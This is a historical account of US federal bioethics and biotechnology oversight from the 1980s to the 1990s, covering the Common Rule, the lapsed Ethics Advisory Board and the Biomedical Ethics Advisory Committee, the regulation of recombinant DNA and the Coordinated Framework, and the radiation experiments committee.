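HHS published the 1981 recommendations on behalf of 19 agencies on March 29, 1982, and took comments until May 28. If the agencies had received the report in December, publication was at least four weeks late. The 180-day period for a decision then ran until late September 1982.

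In May 1982 the chair of the Federal Coordinating Council for Science, Engineering, and Technology, the interagency council attached to the White House science office, appointed a temporary committee to prepare a response. Edward Brandt, HHS's Assistant Secretary for Health, led the committee, whose members came from the affected agencies. They agreed that uniform rules would cut unnecessary regulation and help institutions comply, and they wrote a model policy based on the core of HHS's regulations.

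In October 1983 the council chartered a standing body, the Interagency Human Subjects Coordinating Committee, to continue the work. The director of the Office for Protection from Research Risks chaired it. The White House science office revised the model policy to make the agencies' practice more uniform, and in March 1985 every affected agency concurred.

On June 3, 1986, the science office published the proposed policy together with a formal response to the 1981 report. The proposal drew more than 200 comments. The committee then recast the policy as a common rule, a single regulation that many agencies issue together. On November 10, 1988, the science office announced this version in the Federal Register as the *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, and 66 organizations and individuals commented.

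Most of those comments concerned three points. One was a proposed duty to report scientific misconduct that put subjects at risk. Some commenters said review boards should not act as police, and others pointed out that the government was already writing separate rules on misconduct. The committee deleted the word "misconduct" and kept duties to report unanticipated risks and serious or continuing violations. It also explained that boards did not have to report directly to agency heads, because each institution could choose an official to do so. This was close to what the commission had recommended in 1981.

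On June 18, 1991, the agencies published the final text in the Federal Register as the *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991). Fifteen departments and agencies adopted it as their own regulation, generally effective August 19. They included HUD, Transportation, Education and NASA, the four whose gaps the commission had singled out. The FDA amended its separate rules to conform as far as its statute allowed.

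The CIA, the National Institute of Justice, the White House science office and the American National Red Cross were on the 1982 list but were not among the Common Rule's signatories. The CIA already had to follow HHS's guidelines under an executive order. The National Institute of Justice was part of the Justice Department, which had signed, and the White House science office was coordinating the policy. The agencies kept the Common Rule largely unchanged until they revised it in 2017.

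### Why it took almost ten years

The 1991 notice contains a detailed chronology but no explanation for the delay. The dates do rule out some explanations.

The commission was still open in September 1982, when the agencies first missed a deadline to decide, so its closure cannot explain that delay. It could have complained in its annual report, but eight of its members were replaced that year and the staff were working on several other reports. The formal response came in June 1986, more than three and a half years late. By then no commission existed to receive the agencies' reasons or list their responses for Congress.

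Disagreement over the basic policy explains only part of the wait. The agencies took almost three years to agree on a text, which they did in 1985, and more than six years after that to issue the final rule. They published the first proposal 15 months after agreeing, the second 29 months later, and the final rule 31 months after that. They may still have disagreed over revisions, but they also had to handle hundreds of comments, turn a model policy into a single regulation, and get approval from each department.

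The clause was poorly suited to a recommendation for uniform rules across agencies. Congress had designed it for an agency deciding on its own rules, which HEW could do alone in 1975. Uniformity required many agencies to adopt the same wording, so one slow agency could delay the others. The recommendation was also for the President to require adoption, whereas the clause set deadlines for agencies. The chronology includes no presidential order imposing the policy. Once an agency had accepted a recommendation, the clause required it only to act as quickly as feasible.

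Officials were also under little pressure to hurry. The fetal research rules had come quickly while a congressional ban stopped scientists' work. But in 1981 most agencies already followed HHS's rules in substance, and the commission had found those rules largely adequate, so research could continue while officials negotiated.

The clause still had some effect. HHS cited it as the reason for publishing the recommendations, and the first interagency committee considered the resulting public comments. The committee and its successor then continued to work on the proposal for eight years after the commission closed. It is unclear from the record whether the agencies would have agreed on common rules without the clause, since the Commission on Federal Paperwork had already called for uniformity in 1977.

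### Gray's evaluation

For his 1993 study comparing the reports of the National Commission and the President's Commission, Gray searched databases for citations in court cases, the Federal Register, medical journals and law reviews, and sent questionnaires to former members and staff. He had worked on the National Commission's staff and was a long-term consultant to the President's Commission. He left his own opinions out of the questionnaire results but acknowledged that his experience influenced how he interpreted them.

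The table gives his results for the President's Commission's ten main reports.

| Report | Court cases | Federal Register | Medical journals | Law reviews | Called very successful (of 14 respondents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining Death | 7 | 0 | 50 | 13 | 9 |
| Protecting Human Subjects (1981 survey) | 0 | 37 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Compensating for Research Injuries | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Making Health Care Decisions | 7 | 3 | 34 | 31 | 4 |
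| Whistleblowing in Biomedical Research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment | 36 | 5 | over 100 | 71 | 12 |
| Implementing Human Research Regulations (1983 survey) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Screening and Counseling for Genetic Conditions | 1 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Securing Access to Health Care | 0 | 0 | 21 | 22 | 1 |
| Splicing Life | 0 | 11 | 0 | 15 | 2 |

The 1981 survey had more Federal Register citations than all the other reports together, and Gray traced them to the single recommendation for uniform rules. He warned that the same action could appear many times, so 37 citations do not mean 37 regulatory decisions, and that a report could collect citations without any final rule. The searches also missed state legislation, where *Defining Death* had its main effect. The Medline search of medical journals covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed mentions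 in the body of an article.

The commission's most cited report was *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment*, which was cited in three Supreme Court cases. The members chose the subject themselves, without a request from Congress, after it came up during their work on the definition of death.

The questionnaire results need more caution. Only five of the 18 former members who received the questionnaire replied, compared with nine of 12 former staff members. Six of the National Commission's nine surviving members had replied. Gray took the low response as a sign that the staff had felt more responsible than the members for the President's Commission's work. If so, the ratings mostly record the staff's judgment of their own writing. Many had worked on only one or two reports, and six of the 14 respondents did not rate the 1981 survey.

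Five respondents put that survey among the reports that had been ignored, although by 1993 fifteen departments and agencies had adopted its main recommendation. Gray suggested that philosophers and lawyers had little reason to be proud of the proposal because it had been easy to agree on and involved no difficult ethical question. Some respondents could not tell the two survey reports apart, and people who had worked closely on the reports knew of regulatory effects that others had not noticed. Scholars' opinions are therefore a poor guide to whether a commission has changed how agencies work.

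In the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, an Institute of Medicine committee called the President's Commission effective overall and credited it with influencing ethics, law and later legislation. The committee also praised the National Commission's forcing clause, which it thought had helped turn recommendations into policy.

The 1978 statute for the President's Commission also had a forcing clause, but some of the commission's staff seem to have forgotten it. When Gray asked them why HHS had not adopted the proposals in *Compensating for Research Injuries*, they mentioned the lack of any duty to respond, which the clause had in fact imposed. Gray also attributed the failure to the small number of injuries the commission had identified and to opposition from research institutions. Staff who did not remember the clause in 1993 may not have pressed HHS to obey it a decade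 earlier.

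## Two bioethics bodies that lapsed, 1978 to 1989

The President's Commission finished its reports before closing in 1983, but two other federal bioethics bodies of the period ended with their work unfinished. The Ethics Advisory Board, a standing board in the health department, lasted only from 1978 to 1980, though the department's regulations continued to require its review until 1993. The Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 1985 and controlled, closed in 1989 without issuing a report.

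### The Ethics Advisory Board

The National Commission had recommended a permanent board to review research proposals that raised new ethical questions. Under the Commission's forcing clause, HEW had to accept the idea or publish its objections, and according to the Office of Technology Assessment, refusing looked politically worse than agreeing. HEW wrote the board into its regulations, and the Secretary appointed lawyers, clinicians, researchers, a philosopher, a theologian and a member of the public.

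The board started with eight staff and met about 20 times in two years. It first took up in vitro fertilization, the fertilizing of human eggs outside the body. Under section 46.204(d) of HEW's regulations, the department could not fund research on this technique until the board had reviewed it. In 1979 the board set out the conditions such research should meet to receive federal money. It also reported on fetoscopy, in which a doctor views a fetus through an instrument inserted into the womb, and on requests from two health agencies for exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act. HEW did not act on the 1979 report, but the American Fertility Society used it as background for its own professional guidelines.

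Congress undermined the board by creating the President's Commission in November 1978. Policymakers thought the two bodies did the same job, although the board was meant to judge particular kinds of research as they arose and the commission to study broad questions. Congress persuaded HEW to give the board's money to the commission from fiscal year 1980. That year the department, by then renamed HHS, disbanded the board on the White House science office's instructions. The commission later found other funds, and HHS could have done the same for the board. The forcing clause had required the department to answer the recommendation once, but not to keep the board it had agreed to create.

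### In vitro fertilization research without a reviewer

HHS left section 46.204(d) in place, so it could not lawfully fund research on in vitro fertilization without a board. It no longer had one, which also violated its own regulations. An application could pass scientific review and still go unfunded without any official having to reject it or defend a ban.

NIH estimated that researchers held back more than 100 grant applications between 1980 and 1987 because they knew this. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the figure partly to an official at NIH's child health institute. The estimate is rough because nobody records applications that were never sent. Reviewers would also have rejected some of them on scientific grounds.

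In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment drew attention to the missing board in a report on infertility, and a House subcommittee held a hearing that July. HHS promised a new board and published a draft charter for 21 members, who would serve overlapping four-year terms and meet about ten times a year. Nearly 200 people signed comments on the draft, and a clear majority supported it. Officials revised the charter, but no one signed it before Ronald Reagan left office, and George H. W. Bush's administration did not set up a board either.

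In 1987 NIH scientists proposed to implant nerve tissue from aborted fetuses in patients with Parkinson's disease. With no ethics board to consult, the NIH director took the proposal to the Assistant Secretary for Health, who in 1988 imposed a moratorium on funding such transplants and told NIH to assemble a temporary panel. The panel's 21 members met three times and voted 17 to 4 that the research was acceptable with safeguards. The NIH director agreed, but the HHS Secretary extended the moratorium indefinitely in November 1989. President Clinton lifted it in January 1993.

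That episode weakens the argument that an active board would have freed research on in vitro fertilization. A Secretary who could overrule the panel could probably have overruled a board as well. But he would have had to do so publicly, and Congress and scientists could have attacked the decision, as they did with the moratorium. His predecessors did not have to make such a decision because the board closed in 1980.

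### A committee under Congress

After the President's Commission closed, Albert Gore, then a member of the House, introduced a bill for an independent successor. Robert Cook-Deegan, who later ran the resulting committee's staff, wrote in *The Gene Wars* (1993) that several conservative senators were angry about *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment*. In that report, the commission had concluded that doctors could sometimes stop feeding and hydrating a patient, as they could stop other treatments. The senators wanted any new body to pay more attention to their views, so the negotiators put it under Congress, where some recent AI bills would also place a commission.

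Congress enacted the plan in *Public Law 99-158* (1985), which became law on November 20 when the Senate completed the override of Reagan's veto. The law set up two bodies in the legislative branch. The Biomedical Ethics Board consisted of six senators and six representatives, half of them from each party. It was modeled on the congressional board that oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment. The Board appointed the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, whose fourteen unpaid members would do the actual studies:

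- four people distinguished in biomedical or behavioral research
- three from medicine or other health care
- five from fields such as ethics, theology, law and the social sciences
- two citizens with an interest in the subject and no special expertise

The committee elected its own chair, hired its own director and could obtain information from any federal agency. Its reports went to Congress, and no agency had to respond to them.

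Congress wanted the Board to report "on a continuing basis" and gave committee members staggered four-year terms, but it authorized money for only three fiscal years, ending on September 30, 1988. It also set no deadline for appointing members to either body, although in 1974 it had given the HEW Secretary 60 days to appoint the National Commission.

### Thirty-four months to a first meeting

The committee first met in September 1988, 34 months after the law was enacted and four days before the committee's authorization ran out. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that appointing the Board took nearly a year and appointing the committee took almost two and a half years more. Those periods add up only if the law dates from May 1985, the month that both the office and Cook-Deegan gave. The office relied on Cook-Deegan for much of its history of the committee, which may explain the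 shared mistake. Cook-Deegan wrote that choosing the committee took over two and a half years, so the congressional leaders probably appointed the Board within about five months of enactment.

Most of the delay therefore came from the legislators on the Board. Hostetler, in *Split on Abortion Delays Bioethics Panel*, reported that they chose the twelve expert members in August, which must have been 1987, but could not agree on the two citizens because they differed over abortion. Hostetler also reported that the legislation required each candidate to win at least eight of the Board's twelve votes. The section of the 1985 law that created the Board contains no such requirement, so the rule may have come from somewhere else. It meant that neither party could fill a seat without at least two votes from the other.

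The delay pushed back the deadline for one of the committee's two main assignments, a report on human genetic engineering due 18 months after its members were appointed. The other, a study of fetal research, was due 30 months after the law passed, in May 1988, before the committee had met. The study mattered because Congress had barred the HHS Secretary for three years from granting certain waivers for fetal research while the committee considered whether to allow them.

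In late 1988, Congress gave the committee another 24 months, starting November 4, for the fetal research study and renewed the ban on waivers for the same period, according to the notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. Unlike the rule on in vitro fertilization, the ban had an end date, so it could expire even if the committee never reported.

A deadline for appointments would have made the delay more obvious, but it might not have produced a committee any sooner, because the legislators who could not agree on two citizens would probably have missed it too. The 1985 law had no fallback, such as letting congressional leaders fill seats the Board left empty or letting the committee start work with twelve members.

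### The deadlock of 1989

The committee elected Alexander Capron, who had directed the President's Commission's staff, as its chair. At its second meeting, in February 1989, it took up genetics. LeRoy Walters, who chaired the NIH subcommittee overseeing gene therapy, told the members that seventeen reports from around the world already agreed that treating a patient's ordinary body cells raised no new moral problem. He thought genetic testing needed more attention, and the other invited speakers agreed. The committee decided to study how insurers and employers might use test results to discriminate. It had two full-time staff and was about to commission papers. In *Bioethics on the Congressional Agenda* (1989), Capron described the two bodies' history as politically troubled but thought they were ready to begin.

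The Board was by then falling apart. Senator Lowell Weicker, a liberal Republican, had lost reelection, and Don Nickles, a conservative, had taken his place on the Board. Then Dennis Horan, a committee member and lawyer who opposed abortion, died. Gore, now a senator on the Board, promised conservative colleagues that another opponent of abortion would replace Horan. One of Gore's aides, who did not know about the promise, suggested several leading abortion-rights advocates. When the Board's senators met on March 7, Gore and Senator Gordon Humphrey shouted at each other over who had promised what.

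The senators also had to agree on a chair for the Board. Under the 1985 law, the chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress, and the members from the chamber whose turn it was chose the chair. In 1989 it was the Senate's turn. The six senators, three from each party, had no way to break a tie, and they deadlocked along party lines that matched their positions on abortion.

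The vacancy on the committee was as damaging as the tie. The law let the Board operate with empty seats but did not extend this to the committee. Congress then cut the committee's proposed budget, which would have paid for 12 staff. It also allowed the committee to spend money only if all 14 seats were filled, so a single vacancy could stop its work.

Months of negotiation failed. In September Nickles's staff added language to an appropriations bill that ended the bioethics committee's funding with the fiscal year. Cook-Deegan learned he was losing his job when he called an appropriations committee employee to ask if he would be paid the following week. He had heard a rumor that Henry Waxman, a liberal Democrat in the House, would have closed the bioethics committee if the conservatives had not. Cook-Deegan was not a neutral witness, but he blamed both sides. He thought each believed it had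 already conceded too much to the other.

### Whether abortion politics was decisive

Many observers blamed abortion politics more than the committee's structure. The journal article *Another Bioethics Commission?* (1993) reported that tempers over abortion had prevented the Board from even electing a chair. A paper in the National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995) faulted both the Reagan and Bush administrations' firm opposition to abortion and the distrust between the two camps in Congress. The fate of the fetal tissue panel supports this view. So does the Office of Technology Assessment, which was still producing reports in 1993 although its congressional board had the same even division by party and chamber. This suggests that an even split does not by itself stop a body from working.

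The earlier commissions, however, were able to issue reports despite the dispute over abortion. The National Commission's members were deeply divided over abortion and still produced their recommendations on fetal research within months. Commissioners from outside government wrote those recommendations, and no legislator had a vote on their appointment or on whether their work could continue. The President's Commission also reported on genetic screening without getting caught up in the abortion dispute.

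This comparison does not settle the question either, because the politics had changed. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, legislators and officials generally sponsored commissions and then left them alone in the 1970s, but interfered much more in the 1980s. Early bioethics bodies had also worked with little public attention. A committee built like the National Commission might have had a harder time in 1989 than the Commission had in 1975.

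Abortion better explains why the senators fought, but the committee's structure let their fight end it even though its own members got along. The Board had balanced the committee's members on abortion, expecting them to divide differently on other subjects, and by the second meeting they seemed to be doing so. But the balance made each seat part of a political bargain, so Horan's death reopened negotiations that had taken more than two years. The committee met only twice and never reached fetal research, so nobody knows whether its members would have stayed on good terms.

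The Office of Technology Assessment recommended keeping highly politicized subjects such as abortion out of a commission's mandate and not choosing members for their position on a single issue. It cited New York's Task Force on Life and the Law, a state body whose members the governor appointed. The task force did not take up abortion, and the state enacted all of its recommendations in some form. Congress could not have followed that advice without dropping fetal research, one of the subjects it most wanted the committee to study.

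### The repeal of 1993

In *Finding a Forum for Bioethics in U.S. Public Policy*, Hanna, Cook-Deegan and Nishimi (1993) recommended reviving the Ethics Advisory Board in HHS for research questions and creating a presidential commission for wider ones. Congress instead abolished the Biomedical Ethics Board and repealed the fetal research study in *Public Law 103-43*, enacted on June 10, 1993. The law also canceled the legal effect of section 46.204(d), so research on in vitro fertilization no longer needed approval from the Ethics Advisory Board, which had not existed for thirteen years.

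The same law reversed the effect of having no board. Without one, the HHS Secretary could no longer withhold money on ethical grounds from research that had passed scientific review. To do so, the Secretary had to convene a temporary ethics board, which had 180 days to report. If most of its members supported the research, the Secretary had to fund it unless their finding was "arbitrary and capricious." Congress also counted the 1988 fetal tissue panel's report as a favorable report from such a board, so a later Secretary could not simply restore the moratorium.

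The Secretary still appointed the members and could use a board to restrict research. In June 2019 HHS announced that it would require this additional ethics review for new outside research using tissue from elective abortions (Congressional Research Service, *Human Fetal Tissue Research*, 2019). In an August 2020 report, the board advised HHS to deny most of the requests it reviewed. Press reports had noted that most of the board's members opposed abortion, according to *Federal Bioethics Commissions and Bias Against the Unborn*, published by the Lozier Institute, which also opposes abortion.

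## Genetic engineering: review by interagency committee, 1976 to 1992

The government reviewed genetic engineering mostly through committees of its own officials, whereas outside commissions studied research on human subjects. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA and join pieces from different organisms into "recombinant" molecules. Some of them warned in 1973 that an altered microbe might infect people or spread in the environment. Participants in an international conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on temporary safety rules in February 1975, and NIH issued guidelines on June 23, 1976. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and set containment standards for the rest. According to *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, the guidelines lacked the force of regulations and covered only research that NIH funded.

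### The interagency committee of 1976

NIH wanted the President to extend common standards to other agencies. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that HEW passed on the request but at first heard nothing from the White House. In July, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to apply the guidelines to all federal and private research. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several other cities held hearings on local controls. Ford wrote to the agencies in September, and the Federal Interagency Committee on Recombinant DNA Research first met on November 4, with Fredrickson as its chair.

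About 25 agencies belonged to the committee. Some funded or conducted the research, some regulated it or might do so, and others, such as the State and Justice Departments, had a more general interest. According to *An Overview of the Role of NIH and Other Federal Agencies* (Fredrickson, 1977), the committee had to review federal activity, determine how far the guidelines could reach, and recommend any new laws or executive action.

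The committee quickly reached agreement on the government's own research, and on November 23 every research agency endorsed the guidelines. NIH, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) were already funding genetic engineering research, and the Defense Department, NASA and the energy research agency promised to follow the guidelines if they began any. Fredrickson estimated that the committee's members were responsible for at least 90% of this research in the country. The committee still had to address private companies, which NIH could not penalize by withholding grants.

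A subcommittee of regulators and agency lawyers then examined whether existing law could impose four requirements on everyone: advance review by a local safety committee, compliance with NIH's containment standards, registration in a national list, and enforcement through inspections and penalties. They found a gap in each of the main statutes:

- The Occupational Safety and Health Act did not cover self-employed researchers or state employers, so it could not reach every laboratory.
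- The Toxic Substances Control Act probably covered most recombinant molecules as "chemicals," but it exempted small quantities used for scientific experiments from registration.
- The Hazardous Materials Transportation Act dealt with shipment.
- Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act dealt with communicable human disease. To use it, HEW would have had to assume that the research could cause such disease, and it would still have had no power over risks to plants, animals or the environment.

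The committee concluded that no law or combination of laws would clearly cover all of the research. Agencies could act under existing statutes, but opponents would have a good chance of challenging them in court. The lawyers also generally agreed that a President could not close the gap for privately funded laboratories by executive order.

On March 15, 1977, the committee sent HEW Secretary Joseph Califano its proposals for a law. Fredrickson (1977), in *Summary Statement*, told a Senate subcommittee that HEW should register projects and license facilities. He said the law should cover any production or use of recombinant DNA, so that nobody could escape it by arguing over where research ended and manufacturing began. NIH did not want to do the inspections because it had helped set the standards.

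### Twelve bills and no law

Kennedy introduced the administration's bill, based on the committee's proposals, on April 1. It was one of 12 bills on the subject in that Congress. A rival proposal would have written the NIH guidelines into law and set up a study commission. Kennedy then radically revised the administration's bill. The Senate version would have created an 11-member national commission, including six non-biologists, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*.

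In 1977 an article in the Environmental Law Reporter predicted that a federal law would take shape "very soon." Passage looked likely partly because some scientists wanted a law. At a National Academy of Sciences forum that March, the biologist Norton Zinder asked for federal legislation to prevent chaos among state and city rules. But many researchers disliked the penalties and the licensing. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that new findings had also convinced several of those who first raised the alarm that the work could be done safely, and that they lobbied against the strictest provisions. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House staff paper by Zimmerman, proposed a two-year interim law as a way out of the "legislative morass," but Congress did not pass that either.

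When NIH issued revised guidelines in December 1978, Califano instead directed the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other regulators to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private laboratories. The interagency committee had thought this approach open to legal challenge. He also added nonscientists to NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, the outside panel that had drafted the guidelines, and began appointing its members himself, a power previously held by the NIH director. Fredrickson, who had asked Congress for a statute in 1977, later hoped that nobody would revive the idea. *Regulation of Biotechnology Products*, a 1987 article, reported that most institutions were widely believed to have complied voluntarily, though NIH had no authority over most commercial firms.

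### Splicing Life

The interagency committee had asked whether the research was safe, but not whether people should alter human genes. In 1980 leaders of three national religious organizations wrote to President Carter that no part of government was dealing with that second question. The White House passed the question to the President's Commission.

In *Splicing Life*, published in late 1982, the commission concluded that treating a patient's ordinary body cells resembled other new medical treatments, while changes that a patient's children would inherit raised harder questions. It found that the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had focused on accidents and had not considered the technique's intended uses in people. The commissioners proposed a "next generation" of the committee that would consider both, not be dominated by scientists, and preferably be independent of NIH, which paid for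 much of the research.

The advisory committee accepted the wider subject and stayed at NIH. In 1983 it formed a group to study the report, and in 1984 it set up a working group on human gene therapy under LeRoy Walters. The working group included laboratory scientists, physicians, lawyers and ethicists. In 1985 it produced *Points to Consider*, a list of questions for researchers on topics such as risk, patient selection and consent. The first approved trial of gene therapy began in 1990.

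A body that could already hold up federally funded experiments put the commission's idea into practice. The arrangement depended on NIH's continued support. Under a plan in the Federal Register (1995), researchers would submit gene therapy proposals directly to the FDA, and NIH (1996) proposed to cut the advisory committee from 25 members to 15.

### The White House working group

By 1984 companies wanted to sell genetically engineered products and test some of them outdoors. McChesney (1983) had argued that Congress did not need to pass a new law if agencies could fill the gaps in existing ones and coordinate their work. In spring 1984 the Reagan administration formed a working group under a cabinet council on natural resources and the environment. The group included nine departments, the EPA, the National Science Foundation and several White House offices, among them the budget office and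 the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

The group published a proposal on December 31, 1984, and the final policy on June 26, 1986. OSTP's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) explains why the group did not want a new law. Existing statutes could protect the public sooner and give companies more certainty. A single statute also seemed impractical because genetically engineered products ranged from drugs to pesticides, which different agencies already regulated. The group judged current laws mostly adequate, though some microbial products needed extra requirements. It also wanted to avoid holding back "an infant industry."

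The interagency committee had reached the opposite conclusion in 1977, but it was looking for legal authority over every laboratory, while the working group looked mainly at products. Fredrickson had said that year that existing law already covered many commercial uses. The working group's finding was therefore easier to defend for a new drug, which the FDA would have reviewed anyway, than for a microbe released to break down waste.

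### How the framework assigned a product

The agencies divided products by their use and did not create a separate system for genetic engineering. When several agencies were responsible for a product, one took the lead.

| Product | Lead or only agency | Other agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Human drugs, medical devices and animal drugs | FDA | None |
| Food and food additives | FDA | USDA for meat and poultry |
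| Animal biologics, such as vaccines | USDA | None |
| Plants and animals | USDA | FDA for food uses |
| Microbial pesticides released outdoors | EPA | USDA if the microbe was a plant pest, an animal pathogen or another organism needing its permit |
| Other microbes combining genes from different genera, released outdoors | EPA | USDA on the same condition |

For microbes, officials also had to consider the organism's genetic makeup. An "intergeneric" organism combined genetic material from different genera, the biological grouping just above species. Suppose a company inserted a gene from another genus into a soil bacterium so that the bacterium would kill insects on a food crop:

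1. The intended use made the bacterium a pesticide, so the EPA took the lead under the federal pesticide law, whoever paid for the research.
2. Before an outdoor test, the EPA decided from the type of organism and its possible risks whether a brief notice would do or whether the test needed a full review.
3. If the bacterium contained genetic material from a plant pest, the company could also need a permit from USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service before shipping or releasing it.
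4. To sell the product, the company had to satisfy the EPA's review for marketing. The FDA might also become involved in applying the limits on pesticide residues in food.

If the company had designed the bacterium to break down industrial waste, the EPA would still have led the review, but under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which required notice before manufacture. If the added gene had come from the same genus and none of the source organisms caused disease, the EPA would have asked only for an informational report.

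### The Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee

The agencies still needed to agree on scientific terms such as "intergeneric." On October 31, 1985, the administration set up the Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee within the Federal Coordinating Council for Science, Engineering, and Technology, which was also slowly negotiating the Common Rule. Its members were senior officials from the EPA, USDA, the National Science Foundation and the health department. The NIH director and a National Science Foundation official were to take turns as chair, according to the Pink Sheet's *Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee Established*. The working group had first proposed a stronger board that could review agencies' work, but, as Hoffmann (1989) noted, the committee created instead could only advise and coordinate.

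The committee wrote the framework's definitions of an intergeneric organism and a pathogen. It exempted organisms that had gained only well-understood DNA that regulates other genes and does not code for a product. Each agency then adapted the definitions to its own statutes, and for the time being the agencies used somewhat different meanings of "release into the environment." Debate continued after the exemption, and in *Biotechnology* (1988) the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, made a recommendation to USDA about microbes that had received this kind of regulatory DNA from plant pests.

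The committee's first chair, David Kingsbury of the National Science Foundation, came to think that the agencies were regulating too much. Fox's *U.S. Agencies Seek Balance In Biotechnology Rules* quoted him as saying they had "opened up a complex regulatory world that need not have been." Baskin's *Graham Shakes Up U.S. Biotech Panel* reported that in October 1987, when the committee's charter was due for renewal, the President's science adviser, William Graham, said he had suspended it. He wanted a group that covered a broader subject and was more directly under his control. Graham forced Kingsbury out that month, but the committee survived under the NIH director, James Wyngaarden. The Scientist's *White House Forms Life Sciences Panel* reported that Graham set up a 24-member life sciences committee alongside it.

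The most damaging dispute concerned the EPA's rule for microbes under the Toxic Substances Control Act. In May 1988 the EPA sent a draft to the White House budget office, which reviewed rules before publication. The draft required companies to notify the EPA before selling products made with any intergeneric microbe, using the definition that the coordinating committee had written for the 1986 framework. The committee now objected that the definition would cover more products than the risk justified.

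The EPA replied that the law required notice for any new substance, before anyone had judged its risk. Officials could not easily predict which combinations of traits would be dangerous, and they expected most microbes to pass the initial screening. The committee still thought the approach depended too much on how a microbe was made, but it never specified how a rule based on risk should work. The EPA sent a revised draft in September, failed to win the budget office's support and withdrew it in February 1989. This account comes from GAO's *Biotechnology* (1992), which relied largely on EPA officials, though auditors also checked the facts with the budget office and OSTP.

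In mid-1989 the committee's chair asked a working group to find a compromise on the EPA rule. The group offered four options that November, but the full committee could not choose among them. The chair sent the paper to OSTP, which passed it to the President's Council on Competitiveness, a group of senior officials under Vice President Dan Quayle that reviewed regulations and tried to reduce their burden. The Council took over the committee's policy role in December, and the committee disbanded at about that time. GAO reported no official reason for closing it, but the sequence suggests that it closed because it could not settle the EPA rule. The transfer gave the decision to officials who could overrule an agency.

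Mervis's *Critics Rip U.S. Biotechnology Panel* described other criticism, in a report that accused the committee of encroaching on agencies' authority and hiding its work from the public. Speakers at one of the committee's rare open meetings complained about its closed sessions and said it paid too much attention to regulation. In December 1989, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, recommended that the President revive the committee, add members and open its meetings. By then the committee was already losing its role to the Council.

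The new arrangement was no more open. *Biotechnology Regulation* (GAO, 1992) reports that officials refused GAO's requests between February and April 1992 to interview the Council's staff and see certain documents. The Council's own biotechnology group, which included the EPA, helped prepare principles that OSTP published in July 1990. These covered organisms with "deliberately modified hereditary traits," except those considered safe. The EPA rewrote its rule to match. In February 1992 OSTP dropped that definition and told agencies to oversee a product's introduction only when evidence showed an unreasonable risk. The guidance did not explain how the EPA should apply this test under a law that required notice of new substances before their release.

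### Fast coordination or a settlement with gaps

One argument for the framework is its speed. Officials divided responsibility for a whole industry in a little over two years, while agencies took almost ten to adopt a common rule on human subjects. Existing regulators could start work at once, and in 1989 ACUS saw no need for new legislation to coordinate them. ACUS treated the reach of the existing statutes as a separate question. It asked OSTP and the Office of Technology Assessment to survey the field and determine, for each unregulated activity, whether an agency had chosen not to act or lacked the authority to. In 2010 a presidential commission on synthetic biology also saw no need for a new agency.

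The EPA's rule is the best evidence against doing without a new statute. McChesney's conditions for doing so were that the agencies coordinate and fill gaps, and in this area they failed at both for years. Three trade associations for biotechnology, the industry the framework was meant to help, told GAO that the uncertainty was discouraging investment. At the end of 1993 the EPA still had not published its proposal, according to BioCentury's *EPA to press ahead with long-awaited regulations* (1993). It issued a final rule in 1997, thirteen years after it began work.

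USDA's permit requirements for plants depended largely on whether an organism contained material from a plant pest, so developers could avoid them by using other DNA. In 2011 USDA confirmed that an herbicide-resistant Kentucky bluegrass fell outside its rules because it contained no such material.

The agencies updated the framework in 2017 and continued to rely on the older statutes. That year a National Academies committee found the statutes flexible enough to cover many future products but warned that the agencies' division of jurisdiction could leave gaps or duplicate reviews. It also found the system hard for small companies and individuals to navigate.

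## The radiation experiments committee and the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 1994 to 2001

President Clinton appointed private citizens to an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in January 1994, after reports that the government had funded unethical radiation experiments during the Cold War, including injections of plutonium into patients. He paired the committee's review with one by a council of senior officials whose departments held the records. The committee delivered its final report on October 3, 1995, and the same day Clinton created the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, partly on the committee's advice. He set up both bodies by executive order, and neither order contained a forcing clause, so much depended on what he told agencies to do.

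### Outside members and agency heads

*Executive Order 12891*, published in the Federal Register on January 20, 1994, allowed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments up to 15 members. Clinton appointed 14, whom the committee described as one representative of the general public and 13 experts in fields such as bioethics, nuclear medicine, epidemiology, the history of science, and law. The bioethicist Ruth Faden chaired the committee.

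The council, called the Human Radiation Interagency Working Group, had eight members: the Secretaries of Energy, Defense, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Attorney General, the Director of Central Intelligence, and the heads of NASA and the White House budget office. They ranked well above the officials who had negotiated the Common Rule.

The agencies had to give the committee the information it needed, as far as the law allowed, and the committee decided how to judge the experiments. It considered whether each experiment had a clear medical or scientific purpose, whether subjects received proper medical follow-up, and whether the experiment met the ethical standards of its own time and of the 1990s, including those on informed consent. If former subjects or their descendants faced a health risk, the committee could recommend that an agency notify them.

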